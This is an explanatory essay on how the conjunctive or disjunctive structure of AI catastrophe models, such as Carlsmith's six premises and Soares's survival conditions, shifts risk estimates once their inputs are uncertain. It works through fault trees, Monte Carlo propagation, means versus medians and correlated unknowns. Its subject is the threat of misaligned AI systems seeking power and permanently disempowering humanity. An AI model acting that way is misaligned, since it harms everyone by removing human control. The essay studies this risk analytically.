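# How the logical structure of AI catastrophe models shapes risk estimates when the inputs are uncertain

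## What makes a model of AI catastrophe conjunctive or disjunctive?

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence could permanently end human control over the future, and a number of them have tried to estimate the probability. Because there are no past cases to count, they usually build a small model. They break the catastrophe (or the escape from it) into conditions, judge how probable each condition is, and combine the judgements using the rules of probability.

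The resulting estimates differ widely. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) multiplied six probabilities to get a risk of about 5% by 2070. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on advanced AI safety, put the risk above 90% within the lifetimes of people alive today. Writing as So8res (2022) in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, he listed the many things humanity would have to get right.

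Much of that gap comes from different beliefs about AI, but some of it may come from the structure of the models. In a conjunctive model, catastrophe happens only if every listed condition holds. In a disjunctive model, any one of several failures is enough, so survival requires every safeguard to hold. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives Carlsmith as its example of the first type and Soares as its example of the second. It adds that both types are simplifications, since real disasters can mix the two.

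Multiplying enough probabilities below one gives a small product. Carlsmith's risk estimate may therefore be low because he lists many conditions that must all hold for catastrophe, and Soares's may be high because he lists many that must all hold for survival. Testing this requires some probability theory, so it helps to cover that first.

### Gates and the chain rule

Engineers draw models of this sort as fault trees, which are diagrams showing how basic failures combine through gates to cause an accident, the "top event". An AND gate produces its output only if all its inputs occur, while an OR gate does so if at least one occurs.

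An AND gate describes a cellar that floods if heavy rain falls and its electric pump is not working. If heavy rain has a 20% chance this winter, the pump has a 10% chance of not working, and the two are independent, the chance of a flood is 20% × 10%, or 2%.

Suppose a cellar gets wet if either a pipe bursts, which has a 10% chance, or a drain blocks, which has a 20% chance. This is an OR gate. The cellar stays dry only if the pipe holds (90%) and the drain stays clear (80%). If the two are independent, the chance of both is 72%, so the chance of a wet cellar is 28%. Adding 10% to 20% would give 30%, because it double-counts the cases where both go wrong. The output of an OR gate is always at least as probable as its most probable input, while the output of an AND gate is at most as probable as its least probable input.

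The pump in the first cellar runs on electricity, and storms can cut the power. To calculate the chance of a flood, we therefore need the conditional probability of a pump failure, meaning its probability given that the earlier step, the heavy rain, has happened. If the pump fails in 30% of heavy storms, the chance of a flood is 20% × 30%, or 6%. That is three times the first answer, even though the pump may still be out of action only 10% of the time overall.

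The general form of this calculation is the chain rule:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(Aₙ given A₁ to Aₙ₋₁)

The rule is exact. It does not assume that the steps are independent, because each factor already takes the earlier steps into account. A forecaster can still misjudge a factor, for instance by writing down 10% for the pump out of habit when the right number is 30%, but that is an error in the input, not in the multiplication.

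### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It concerns what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capability (they outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, engineering, strategy or persuasion), agentic planning (they make and carry out plans to achieve objectives) and strategic awareness (they have a reasonably accurate picture of what they would gain by holding power). He worries that such a system, if its objectives are faulty, will seek power over people because power helps with almost any objective.

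He turned the worry into six premises and gave each a probability conditional on all the ones before it.

| | By 2070, given the rows above | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
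| 4 | Some deployed systems do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5 | This scales up until roughly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically cuts the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 65% for a trillion-dollar disaster is high, but it assumes a world where dangerous systems are already feasible, profitable, hard to make safe and tempting to deploy. It is not his estimate of the chance of such a disaster as seen from 2021. Even in that world, he saw reasons to doubt that the disaster would happen: people would probably have had smaller accidents to learn from, the systems' abilities might be limited, and companies have strong motives to avoid mistakes of that size. For the fifth premise, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about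 six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the end of human control. The first premise is only that the machines can exist by 2070, and taking it as given raises the product from 5% to about 8%.

In an appendix, Carlsmith cut the argument to three premises to see whether the number of steps was driving the result. He gave 65% to feasibility, 35% to aligned systems being harder to build than unsafe ones that look worth deploying, and 20% to catastrophe given both, which multiply to a little under 5%. The second figure was 40% in the six-premise version, which assumed strong incentives. He lowered it because he thought fewer unsafe systems would look worth deploying without those incentives. If alignment is harder in 40% of worlds with strong incentives, and 80% of worlds have them, then an overall figure of 35% implies that it is harder in about 15% of the worlds without them. The six-premise product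 treats all worlds without strong incentives as safe.

Carlsmith called his estimate a lower bound, since catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two to allow for this. He also asked readers to treat the numbers as very tentative.

Carlsmith moved away from these figures within a year or so. A note he added to the report in May 2022 puts the total above 10%, but it gives no new figures for the six premises, so readers can't tell which step he had come to think more likely. In his latest statement, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), he wrote that the technology AI companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. That claim is broader than the one in the report and has no end date or list of premises, so the three figures are not directly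 comparable. Still, his estimate has clearly risen, and the familiar 5% has not been his view for years.

### Soares's conditions for survival

Soares describes the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities) this way: "Saving the world requires threading the needle; destroying the world is the default." He wrote his post because people kept thinking he believed the opposite, that AGI would ruin the world only if a long series of unlucky events lined up.

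His conditions for survival fall into three groups, each with a list of its own that he describes as incomplete.

The first group concerns the state of the world. There must be a way to deploy an early AGI that stops anyone else from destroying the world, and a leading organisation must know of it and accept it. That organisation needs time to build the system, align it and use it. Soares thinks this very likely requires either a lead of several years over everyone else or rivals that are all cautious and friendly. Governments must also not block the attempt through erratic action.

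The second is technical. People working on alignment have to be close enough to AGI development to shape it. They have to foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and work on the problems productively. Either many people must be able to do the work in parallel, or they must have a lot of time. They must also do much of the work before there is an AGI to study, unless the world can hold off on deploying a dangerous one until they finish.

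The third is about what happens inside the organisations. The teams that get there first must care about alignment in the right way, and their management must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one under heavy social and time pressure. Somebody must notice the warning signs and have enough standing to be heard. The teams must also avoid splitting up or leaking what they know.

Soares assigned no probability to any of these items, so his "above 90%" is an overall judgement that cannot be checked by multiplication. He called the list a toy model and acknowledged that a good enough technical solution might make up for poor teamwork or poor coordination. Humanity might also avoid the problem altogether, for example by learning to copy human brains into computers first, and the chance of survival is at least the chance of that, however many conditions he lists. He also accepted that the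 conditions are correlated, which makes the chance of meeting them all higher than the product of their separate chances. His figure excludes misuse of AI by people.

A commenter on the post, titotal, complained that Soares had almost taken it for granted that an early AI which turned against humanity would win, without listing this as a premise. Much of a model's content depends on which premises it lists. Carlsmith puts the step from serious damage to total defeat at 40%, making it one of the steps that leave the most room for hope, but Soares's model does not list it. Conversely, Carlsmith covers the difficulty of alignment in a single premise, while Soares divides it into several requirements.

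### Renaming the steps changes nothing

Carlsmith's appendix rewords his model in a way that might seem to switch it from one type to the other. He negates all six premises, so "it will become possible to build APS systems" at 65% becomes "it won't" at 35%. The six negated premises have probabilities of 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%, and humanity avoids catastrophe if any one of them is true.

The estimate can also be broken down by which premise fails first. In 35% of worlds, nobody can build the systems by 2070. In another 13%, building them is feasible but there is no strong reason to do so. In a further 31.2%, aligned systems turn out not to be much harder to build than misaligned ones. The fourth premise fails first in 7.3% of worlds, the fifth in 8.1% and the last in 0.3%. Together these make up 94.9%, which leaves the same 5.1% chance of catastrophe as before.

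It has to be. Call the six comforting statements defences and write qᵢ for the chance that defence i holds when the earlier ones have failed. A defence holds exactly when the matching premise is false, so qᵢ = 1 − pᵢ. The chance that not one of the six holds is

(1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − q₆) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆

which is the chance that all six steps happen.

The two descriptions still give the same answer when the inputs are uncertain. Suppose Carlsmith replaced each fixed pᵢ with a range and had a computer draw values from the ranges many thousands of times. A draw that puts the third premise at 70% puts the third defence at 30%, so the product for that draw is the same under either description. Since this holds for every draw, the whole distribution of answers is also the same, including its average, midpoint and extremes. The answer can differ only if the new wording leads the modeller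 to pick ranges that do not mirror the old ones. People may well do that, but it changes the inputs rather than the structure. Carlsmith included the reworded version because he suspected that readers feel virtuous when they give low probabilities to claims, whatever the claims are.

Soares had already made the main point in his review of the report, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Seeing 5% turn into 95% did not reassure him, because the reworded argument still made catastrophe the outcome with many requirements. He feared that the final number depended on "which side gets the conjunctions". He argued that testing for this requires a separate model in which survival is the outcome with many requirements, and he sketched one. In his sketch, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy, and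 the research culture approaches alignment seriously and competently. Someone trying to sound suitably unsure might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to 22.5% and leave a 77.5% chance of disaster. Soares did not endorse these numbers, but offered them to show what it feels like when the multiplication lowers the probability of survival instead of catastrophe.

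Carlsmith replied that Soares's sketch depends on whether survival really "needs" every condition listed, since there is surely some chance of surviving with less than 20 years' notice, or of a mediocre research community solving an easy problem. He was right, and the same objection applies to his own six premises, because catastrophe can happen even if one of them is false. Multiplying the probabilities of the conditions for catastrophe therefore gives a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe, and doing the same for survival gives a lower bound on the probability of survival. The gap between each bound and the true probability depends on how strictly the outcome requires the listed conditions.

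Carlsmith thinks an argument has a "true" degree of conjunctiveness, which a good formulation brings out. His example is a prediction that you will win the lottery and then, next New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. This prediction requires several unlikely events, and anyone who judged its probability without considering them separately would be fooling themselves. Soares accepted the general idea but disagreed about AI catastrophe. In his view, survival has a long list of requirements, whereas Carlsmith had presented it as having many easy routes. Rewording the argument can't settle this disagreement, because it is about whether things will go well unless a lot goes wrong or badly unless a lot goes right.

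A conjunctive model can still produce a high estimate. In the same review, Soares assigned his own probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% to the premises in Carlsmith's three-premise version and got 77%.

### Doubt about the numbers and doubt about the model

So far each condition has had a single probability, but few people who work on these questions feel justified in being that precise. When Carlsmith tried low-end and high-end values for his premises, the total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations were fresh in his mind. This uncertainty about the numbers put into a model is called parameter uncertainty, or meta-uncertainty by some authors. It is expressed as a distribution over each input probability.

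A distribution over a probability makes sense for a bag of bent coins, where half might land heads 10% of the time and half 90%, and one does not know which coin one has drawn. There is no such bag for AI, and it is odd for a person to say there is a 50% chance that their own probability is above 90%, since they should be able to tell what it is. In a footnote on a related matter, Carlsmith suggested a better reading, in which the person gives a 50% chance that they would put the probability above 90% after six months' thought. A range around an input is then a forecast of where one's judgement might settle with more reflection or evidence.

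The two most common ways to summarise a distribution in a single number, the median and the mean, can differ widely. Suppose five views about an event seem equally credible, and they put its probability at 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 40%. The median, or middle value, is 5%. The mean, the sum divided by five, is 12%. If the highest view were 90% instead of 40%, the mean would rise to 22% and the median would not change. The mean is the share of such cases in which one would expect the event to occur. If there were 500 cases and each view were correct in 100 of them, one would expect 1 + 2 + 5 + 12 + 40 = 60 events, which is 12% of 500. The median describes the spread of opinion and is a weaker guide to how often the event would occur.

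Structural uncertainty, by contrast, is doubt about which steps, routes and connections the model should contain. Carlsmith mentions people who build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. However wide a range he gave to his second premise, the product would still count that world as safe, because the model has no path from weak incentives to catastrophe. He also worried more generally that his whole account felt like "a very specific way things could go" and that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. For Soares, the same kind of doubt is a source of hope, because one of the few chances of survival he sees is that his entire model is badly off for some reason he has not seen.

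The two kinds of doubt need different treatment, and parameter uncertainty raises the suspicion about structure most sharply. Suppose two modellers each list six conditions and give each one a conditional probability of 80%, for a product of 26%. One treats the conditions as requirements for catastrophe, so the risk is 26%. The other treats them as requirements for survival, so the risk is 74%. The modellers disagree about the world, so their different answers are not suspicious. Now suppose both treat 80% as the middle of a range, and are equally careful and equally unsure. Any effect this has on the product changes the chance of catastrophe in the first model and the chance of survival in the second. The question is whether, with equally reasonable inputs, the choice of structure pushes the risk estimate up or down.

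## What happens to the answer when each input is uncertain?

Adding independent uncertainty to the inputs without changing their means doesn't change the mean risk estimate, whichever structure the model has. The median usually does change. It tends to fall when catastrophe requires every step to happen and to rise when survival requires every safeguard to work, so if two equally unsure modellers use different structures and report medians, their estimates will diverge.

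"Independent" here describes the modeller's uncertainty, not the events. Carlsmith's conditional probabilities already allow for links between his steps. The further assumption is that finding out one of those probabilities is at the high end of its range wouldn't change your estimates of the others. This is often false, because a single unknown can affect several steps, and then the mean can change too. The independent case is still the place to start, since it shows the effect of uncertainty on its own.

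### Monte Carlo propagation

The usual way to carry uncertainty through a model is Monte Carlo propagation, which replaces algebra with a large number of random trials. *Bayesian Inference in Risk Assessment* (Smith and Koonce, 2015), a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the procedure. The modeller first gives each input a distribution instead of a single value. A computer then draws one value for each input, runs the model with those values, and records the answer. It repeats this thousands of times with fresh draws. The average of the recorded answers estimates the mean, the middle one estimates the median, and the value that 95% of them fall below estimates the 95th percentile.

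To draw a value, the computer can pick a random number between 0 and 1 and treat it as a percentile. If it picks 0.95, it uses the value that the input has a 95% chance of falling below.

Smith and Koonce give the example of an accident that needs two failures, A and B. The probability of A could be anywhere from 0 to 40%, and that of B anywhere from 0 to 20%, with all values in each range equally likely. The first random draw gives about 30% for A and 8.2% for B, which multiply to 2.5%. After ten draws, the products average 2.6%. The true mean is 2%, the product of A's average of 20% and B's average of 10%. These ten draws happened to come out high.

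More draws reduce this kind of error, though slowly. The typical error in the estimated mean is the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of the number of draws, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. Latin hypercube sampling needs fewer draws for the same accuracy. It divides each input's distribution into equally probable slices, takes one value from every slice, and matches the values for different inputs at random. Smith and Koonce think the choice between the two methods matters much less than checking that the results have stopped changing as the number of draws increases.

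### Six steps at 90% or 30%

Suppose catastrophe requires six steps. For each step, the modeller thinks the conditional probability is equally likely to be 90% or 30%, and the six uncertainties are independent. Each input then has a mean of 60%. A modeller who ignored the uncertainty and used 60% for every step would get 0.6⁶, or about 4.7%.

A Monte Carlo run of this model is like tossing six coins, writing 90% for each head and 30% for each tail, and multiplying the six percentages. Simulation isn't needed, because the coins can land in only 64 equally likely ways and the product depends only on the number of heads.

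| Inputs at 90% | Chance of this mix | Risk if catastrophe needs all six steps | Risk if survival needs all six safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 0.07% | 99.93% |
| 1 | 9.4% | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 23.4% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| 4 | 23.4% | 5.9% | 94.1% |
| 5 | 9.4% | 17.7% | 82.3% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 53.1% | 46.9% |

When catastrophe requires all six steps, the mean risk is 4.7%, the same as without the uncertainty. The median is 2.0%, which is the risk when exactly three inputs are at 90%. The 20 combinations like this fall in the middle of the 64, because 22 have fewer inputs at 90% and so a lower risk, and 22 have more and so a higher risk.

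The last column describes a different modeller, who thinks survival requires all six safeguards to hold and is unsure about each in the same way. The mean chance of survival is 4.7% and the median is 2.0%, so the mean risk is 95.3%, again unchanged, and the median risk is 98.0%.

A modeller who replaces fixed values of 60% with these ranges and reports the median will cut the risk by more than half in the first model and raise it in the second, without having learned anything new about AI. The increase in the second model looks small only because the risk was already close to 100%; the chance of survival in that model also falls by more than half.

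### Why the means stay where they were

The mean stays the same because, for independent quantities, the average of a product equals the product of the averages. If two of the steps are each equally likely to be 90% or 30%, the four equally likely products are 81%, 27%, 27% and 9%. These average 36%, which is 60% × 60%.

To prove it in general, let X and Y be two uncertain inputs and write E for the mean. The mean of the product adds up every possible product xy, weighted by its probability. Independence means that the probability of a pair of values is the probability of x times the probability of y, and the sum then separates:

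E[XY] = Σₓ Σᵧ xy P(X = x) P(Y = y) = (Σₓ x P(X = x)) × (Σᵧ y P(Y = y)) = E[X] × E[Y]

For inputs that can take any value in a range, integrals replace the sums. A third independent input is also independent of the product XY, so the same step extends the rule to three inputs, then four, and so on. Smith and Koonce apply the rule to the chance that two emergency generators both fail to start, when the engineer has a separate, independent estimate for each.

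The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the distributions. Each input could be equally likely to take either of two values, or follow a bell curve or a uniform distribution, and only its mean would affect the mean of the answer. The same argument covers the disjunctive case, where the risk is 1 minus a product of independent terms, so the mean risk is 1 minus the product of their means.

Models that mix AND and OR gates behave in the same way, provided the basic events are independent of each other. Pick any input and call its probability p. The basic event either happens or it doesn't, so the probability of the accident is

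p × P(accident if it happens) + (1 − p) × P(accident if it does not)

This formula is linear in p, so averaging the answer over the possible values of p gives the same result as using the average value of p. The same is true of each other input. If the uncertainties are independent, a modeller who wants only the mean risk can therefore skip the simulation and use the mean of every input.

### Why the medians move

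In the six-step example, raising one input from 30% to 90% triples the product. With three inputs at each value, the risk is 2.0%. Raising two more inputs to 90% adds about 16 percentage points, while lowering two to 30% subtracts less than 2. Most combinations therefore give a risk near zero, and the distribution has a long tail to the right. About two thirds of the combinations give a risk below the mean. The seven combinations with at least five inputs at 90% are 11% of the total but account for 53% of the mean.

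The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent terms tends towards a symmetrical bell curve. Converting back from logarithms compresses the lower half of the curve and stretches the upper half, giving the product a long upper tail. A quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve exactly has a lognormal distribution, and products of many factors often come close to this.

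The middle case has three inputs at 90% and three at 30%, which multiply to the same figure as six inputs at 52%. That 52% is the geometric mean of 90% and 30% (the square root of their product). The geometric mean of two different positive numbers is always below their ordinary average, which here is 60%. Each extra pair of steps raises the ratio of the mean to the median. With two steps, the mean is 36% and the median is 27%. With twelve, the mean is 0.22% and the median is 0.04%, so the mean is more than five times as large. A modeller who splits an argument into more and more steps, and puts the same wide range on each, can push the median almost as low as they like relative to the mean.

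There is a formula for the spread as well. De Vasconcelos, Soares and colleagues (2019), in *Treatment of Uncertainties in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, use the coefficient of variation, C, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For an AND gate with n independent inputs,

1 + C² = (1 + C₁²) × (1 + C₂²) × … × (1 + Cₙ²)

Each input in the example has a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, so its C is 0.5. The right-hand side is 1.25⁶, or about 3.8, which makes C about 1.7 for the product. The risk then has a mean of 4.7% and a standard deviation of about 7.8 percentage points. The average of 100 Monte Carlo draws would typically differ from that mean by 0.8 points, and the average of 10,000 draws by 0.08. The formula is the same for an OR gate, except that each standard deviation is divided by the mean chance that the event does not happen. For the six-safeguard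 model, it also gives a standard deviation of 7.8 points.

The formula gives the median only if one assumes a shape for the answer's distribution. If one treats the six-step product as lognormal, its median is 2.4%, while the correct value is 2.0%. De Vasconcelos and colleagues made the same assumption for two engineering fault trees and compared their results with Monte Carlo results from earlier work. For a simple tree with seven basic events, the median and outer percentiles were all within 4% of the Monte Carlo values. For a nuclear core melt tree, their median was about 26% too high.

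Uncertainty doesn't always move the median in the direction the six-step example suggests. Smith and Koonce simulate an OR gate with ten independent inputs, each with a failure probability of around 1%, and get a mean of 9.9% and a median of 9.6%, so the median risk of this disjunctive model is slightly below the mean. Each component almost certainly works, but there is a small chance that it is much less reliable than expected. Most combinations are therefore a bit safer than average. When there are few steps, or the inputs are skewed like this, the direction has to be worked out case by case. The tendency towards a low product dominates when there are many steps and the ranges are wide relative to the probabilities, which is roughly the situation of someone modelling an AI catastrophe in six uncertain stages.

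### When the median of each input is held fixed

So far, the mean of each input has stayed fixed as uncertainty was added. Modellers often hold the median fixed instead, which can change the mean of the final answer.

The easiest way to express uncertainty about a probability is to work with its log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 80% has odds of 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that, about 1.39. Log-odds can be any number, while probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. A modeller can therefore put a bell curve on the log-odds, and every draw will convert back to a valid probability. The resulting distribution is called logit-normal, and published attempts to add uncertainty to Carlsmith's premises have used it.

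Suppose the median is 80% and the standard deviation is 1 in log-odds. One standard deviation up gives log-odds of 2.39, or a probability of 92%. One standard deviation down gives 0.39, or 60%. The two moves are equal in log-odds, but the first adds 12 percentage points and the second takes away 20, because there is less room above 80% than below it. The mean is therefore lower than the median, at about 76%. (It has no simple formula, but one can compute it numerically or use approximations of the kind that *Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings* (2017) checks against Monte Carlo results.)

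When an input's median is below 50%, its mean is higher than its median, so a median of 20% goes with a mean of about 24%. In general, the mean lies between the median and 50%, and it gets closer to 50% as the uncertainty grows. With a very wide bell curve, nearly all the draws land close to 0 or 1, about half at each end, so the mean is close to 50% whatever the median.

A shift of a few percentage points in each input adds up over a chain. The two modellers described earlier each put six conditions at 80%, which gave a risk of 26% when catastrophe needed all six and 74% when survival did. If each keeps 80% as the median and adds a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the mean of each input falls to about 76%, and the mean of the product falls to 0.76⁶, or about 19%. The mean risk is then 19% for the first modeller and 81% for the second, with medians of roughly 18% and 82%. In this case,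 most of the change in the median risk comes from the lower input means, and skew adds only a little. If the six medians were 20% instead, the input means would be higher than the medians, and the mean of the product would be 0.019%, nearly three times the 0.006% obtained by multiplying the medians.

This case still follows the rule that the mean of the answer is the product of the input means. The answer's mean fell because the modellers lowered the input means from 80% to 76% when they chose how to express their doubt. Whether they should have done so depends on what the 80% stood for. If it was the median of a set of expert answers, the mean is lower and 76% is the right figure to use. If it was the modeller's own current probability, the mean should have stayed at 80%. A range that forecasts where someone's judgement will settle has to average to the probability they give now, since someone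 who expects to settle at 76% on average has no reason to say 80% today.

To keep the mean at 80% with the same spread in log-odds, the modeller has to raise the median to about 84%. An easier option is a beta distribution, which also stays between 0 and 1 and has a mean of a/(a + b), where a and b are its two parameters. Setting a = 8 and b = 2 gives a fairly narrow range, while a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 puts most of the probability near 0 and 1. Both distributions have a mean of exactly 80%, so the product of six independent inputs of either kind has a mean of 26%.

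### Lognormal inputs

Engineers often describe an uncertain failure probability with a lognormal distribution, which Smith and Koonce recommend as convenient when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Engineers state the distribution's width as an error factor, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. In the first fault tree that de Vasconcelos and colleagues analyse, one component has a median failure probability of 0.1%, a mean of 0.125% and an error factor of 3, so its 95th percentile is 0.3%.

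The mean of a lognormal is always above its median, and an error factor of 3 makes it 25% higher whatever the median is. Multiplying independent lognormals gives another lognormal whose median is the product of their medians. Giving six independent inputs an error factor of 3 while holding their medians fixed therefore leaves the median of the product unchanged but raises its mean to 3.8 times the median. With logit-normal inputs at 80%, by contrast, both the mean and the median fell. The lognormal and logit-normal are nearly the same when probabilities are small, because the odds of a rare event are almost equal to its probability. They differ for likely events because a lognormal has no upper limit.

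A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, but this hardly matters for rare failures. One of the least reliable items in the core-melt tree has a mean failure probability of 10% and an error factor of 5, and only about 0.2% of its draws would be above 100%. But if a step has a median of 80% and an error factor of 3, its 95th percentile is 240%, its mean is 100%, and about 37% of its draws are above 100%. Discarding those impossible draws doesn't fix the input, because the mean of the rest is only about 59%. Carlsmith's six premises have probabilities between 40% and 95%, so anyone adding uncertainty to them needs a distribution that stops at 100%.

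## What changes when one unknown affects several steps?

The six-step example had a separate unknown for each step. If a single unknown sets all six probabilities, each step still has an average probability of 60%, but the mean risk changes. It rises from 4.7% to 26.6% in the conjunctive model, where catastrophe requires every step, and falls from 95.3% to 73.4% in the disjunctive model, where survival requires every safeguard. Shared uncertainty can therefore change the mean as well as the median.

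One such unknown is how difficult it will be to make advanced AI systems pursue the objectives their developers intend. If it is very difficult, Carlsmith's third premise is more likely to be true. So are his fourth and fifth, because more of the deployed systems would seek power and people would find them harder to correct. Another unknown, in Soares's model, is the competence of the leading AI organisations, which affects whether they notice warning signs, can tell a real solution from a fake one, and keep what they know from leaking.

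### Linked events and linked estimates

Conditional probabilities already account for links between the events themselves, as with the cellar pump that fails in storms. Bozoki and Kohut (1987), in *Interfacing Systems LOCA at PWRs*, used them to estimate how often a nuclear reactor would lose both of the valves that keep its high-pressure cooling water out of pipes built for low pressure. In one set of pipes, Bozoki and Kohut put the second valve's chance of leaking at 93%, because corrosion and boron deposits so often stopped it from closing properly.

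Now suppose an engineer has put all the right conditional probabilities into the model but is unsure how reliable this type of valve is. The engineer estimates both valves' failure probabilities from the same failure records. If those records make the type look more reliable than it is, both estimates will be too low. Nuclear engineers call this state-of-knowledge correlation, a term used in the Electric Power Research Institute's guide *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008). It arises even if neither valve physically affects the other. Ferson and Sentz note in *Dependence among probability boxes in fault trees* that events can be independent even when the information about their probabilities is not.

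In *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022) first vary the link between two events while keeping the uncertainties about their probabilities independent. They then vary the link between those uncertainties while keeping the events independent. Either change can greatly alter the result.

A common-cause failure, such as a fire that disables both valves, links the events themselves. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) lists vibration, humidity, contamination and flooding among the other possible causes, and reports that such failures often matter more than random hardware faults. Better records would reduce the state-of-knowledge correlation, but they would not prevent the fire.

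### Covariance

Let X and Y be two uncertain probabilities. Their covariance measures how far they tend to be high or low together:

cov(X, Y) = E[(X − E[X]) × (Y − E[Y])]

Multiplying out the brackets gives XY − X·E[Y] − Y·E[X] + E[X]·E[Y]. On average, each of the two middle terms equals −E[X]·E[Y], and one of them cancels the last term. That leaves cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X]·E[Y], or

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + cov(X, Y)

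Independent quantities have a covariance of zero, so the earlier rule holds and the mean of their product is the product of their means. If X and Y tend to be high together, their covariance is positive and the mean of an AND gate is higher than the product of their means.

For an OR gate whose two events are independent once their probabilities are fixed, the chance of at least one event is X + Y − XY. Its mean is

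E[X] + E[Y] − E[X] × E[Y] − cov(X, Y)

so the OR gate loses exactly as much as the AND gate gains. Take two steps that are each equally likely to be 90% or 30%. With separate unknowns, the chance of both is 36% on average and the chance of at least one is 84%. If one coin sets both, the chance of both is either 81% or 9%, which averages 45%, and the chance of at least one falls to 75%. The covariance is 9 percentage points.

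A shared unknown can also push two steps in opposite directions, which makes their covariance negative and lowers the mean of a conjunctive model. For example, if misaligned AI systems turn out to be clumsy, they might be more likely to cause a trillion dollars of damage in plain view but less likely to go on to take control, because people would see the problem and respond. If one step is at 90% exactly when the other is at 30%, the chance of both is always 27%, compared with an average of 36% when the unknowns are separate.

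### Two valves with one failure probability

The classic engineering example comes from *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations*, a 1981 paper by George Apostolakis and Stanley Kaplan. An accident requires two identical valves to fail, and they share one uncertain failure probability, X. The chance that both fail is X², and its mean is the square of the mean of X plus the variance of X, so an engineer who only squares the mean underestimates the risk by the variance.

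If X is lognormal, and its logarithm has mean μ and standard deviation σ, there is a standard formula for the average of any power of X:

E[Xᵏ] = exp(kμ + k²σ²/2)

Setting k = 2 gives E[X²] = exp(2μ + 2σ²). Setting k = 1 and squaring gives (E[X])² = exp(2μ + σ²). Dividing one by the other gives

E[X²] = (E[X])² × exp(σ²)

If the 95th percentile is 10 times the median, the error factor is 10. On a bell curve the 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so σ is ln(10)/1.645, or about 1.40. Then exp(σ²) is about 7.1, so the true mean chance of a double failure is about seven times what the engineer gets by squaring the mean.

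For example, if the median failure probability is 0.1%, the mean is 0.27%. Squaring the mean gives about 7 double failures per million demands, while the correct figure is about 50. The difference comes from the upper tail, because valves that are ten times as likely to fail as the median make a double failure a hundred times as likely. The cases where the valves are better than expected don't offset this increase.

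For n identical valves, the ratio is exp(n(n − 1)σ²/2). With three valves and an error factor of 10, it is more than 350. However, if the median failure probability of each valve is 0.1%, almost a quarter of the mean probability that all three fail comes from valve failure probabilities above 100%. With an error factor of 3, the ratio is 1.6 for two valves and 3.8 for three.

To include the correlation in a Monte Carlo run, the engineer draws one failure probability in each trial and uses it for every valve of that type. US industry standards require analysts to account for the correlation when it is significant, but in the plant models that EPRI surveyed, it usually raised the total frequency of core damage by less than 10%. Many combinations of failures could cause an accident at a plant, and in most of them no two components share an estimate. When two components that share an estimate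 must both fail and the error factor is 10, the correlation raises the total by less than 10% as long as combinations containing such pairs contribute less than about 2% of the total. With an error factor of 3, the limit is about 18%. EPRI also found that common-cause failures, which plant models usually include separately, tend to add more to the mean than the correlation does. The correlation can still matter a lot for accidents that require several valves to rupture together.

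In a six-step model of AI catastrophe, only one combination of events leads to catastrophe, so an unknown shared by several steps affects the whole risk estimate. Separate evidence about each step would weaken this effect, just as separate records for each use of a pump do in a power plant.

### The six steps with one coin

If the steps share one unknown, each Monte Carlo trial uses one coin toss instead of six, and that toss sets every step to 90% or every step to 30%. The six steps multiply to 53.1% in the first case and 0.07% in the second, so the mean is 26.6%. Almost all of the risk comes from the half of the trials in which every step is 90%.

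The steps might also share unknowns in smaller groups. Two steps that depend on the same coin flip have a mean product of 45%, as above, so three such pairs, each with its own coin flip, have a mean product of 45% × 45% × 45%, or 9.1%.

| How the unknowns are shared | Mean risk if catastrophe needs all six steps | Mean risk if survival needs all six safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Six separate unknowns | 4.7% | 95.3% |
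| Three unknowns, two steps each | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| Two unknowns, three steps each | 14.3% | 85.7% |
| One unknown for all six | 26.6% | 73.4% |

The standard deviation also grows, from 7.8 percentage points with six separate unknowns to 26.5 with one. With one coin, the median is no longer useful, because half the trials give 0.07%, half give 53.1%, and any number between them divides the trials equally.

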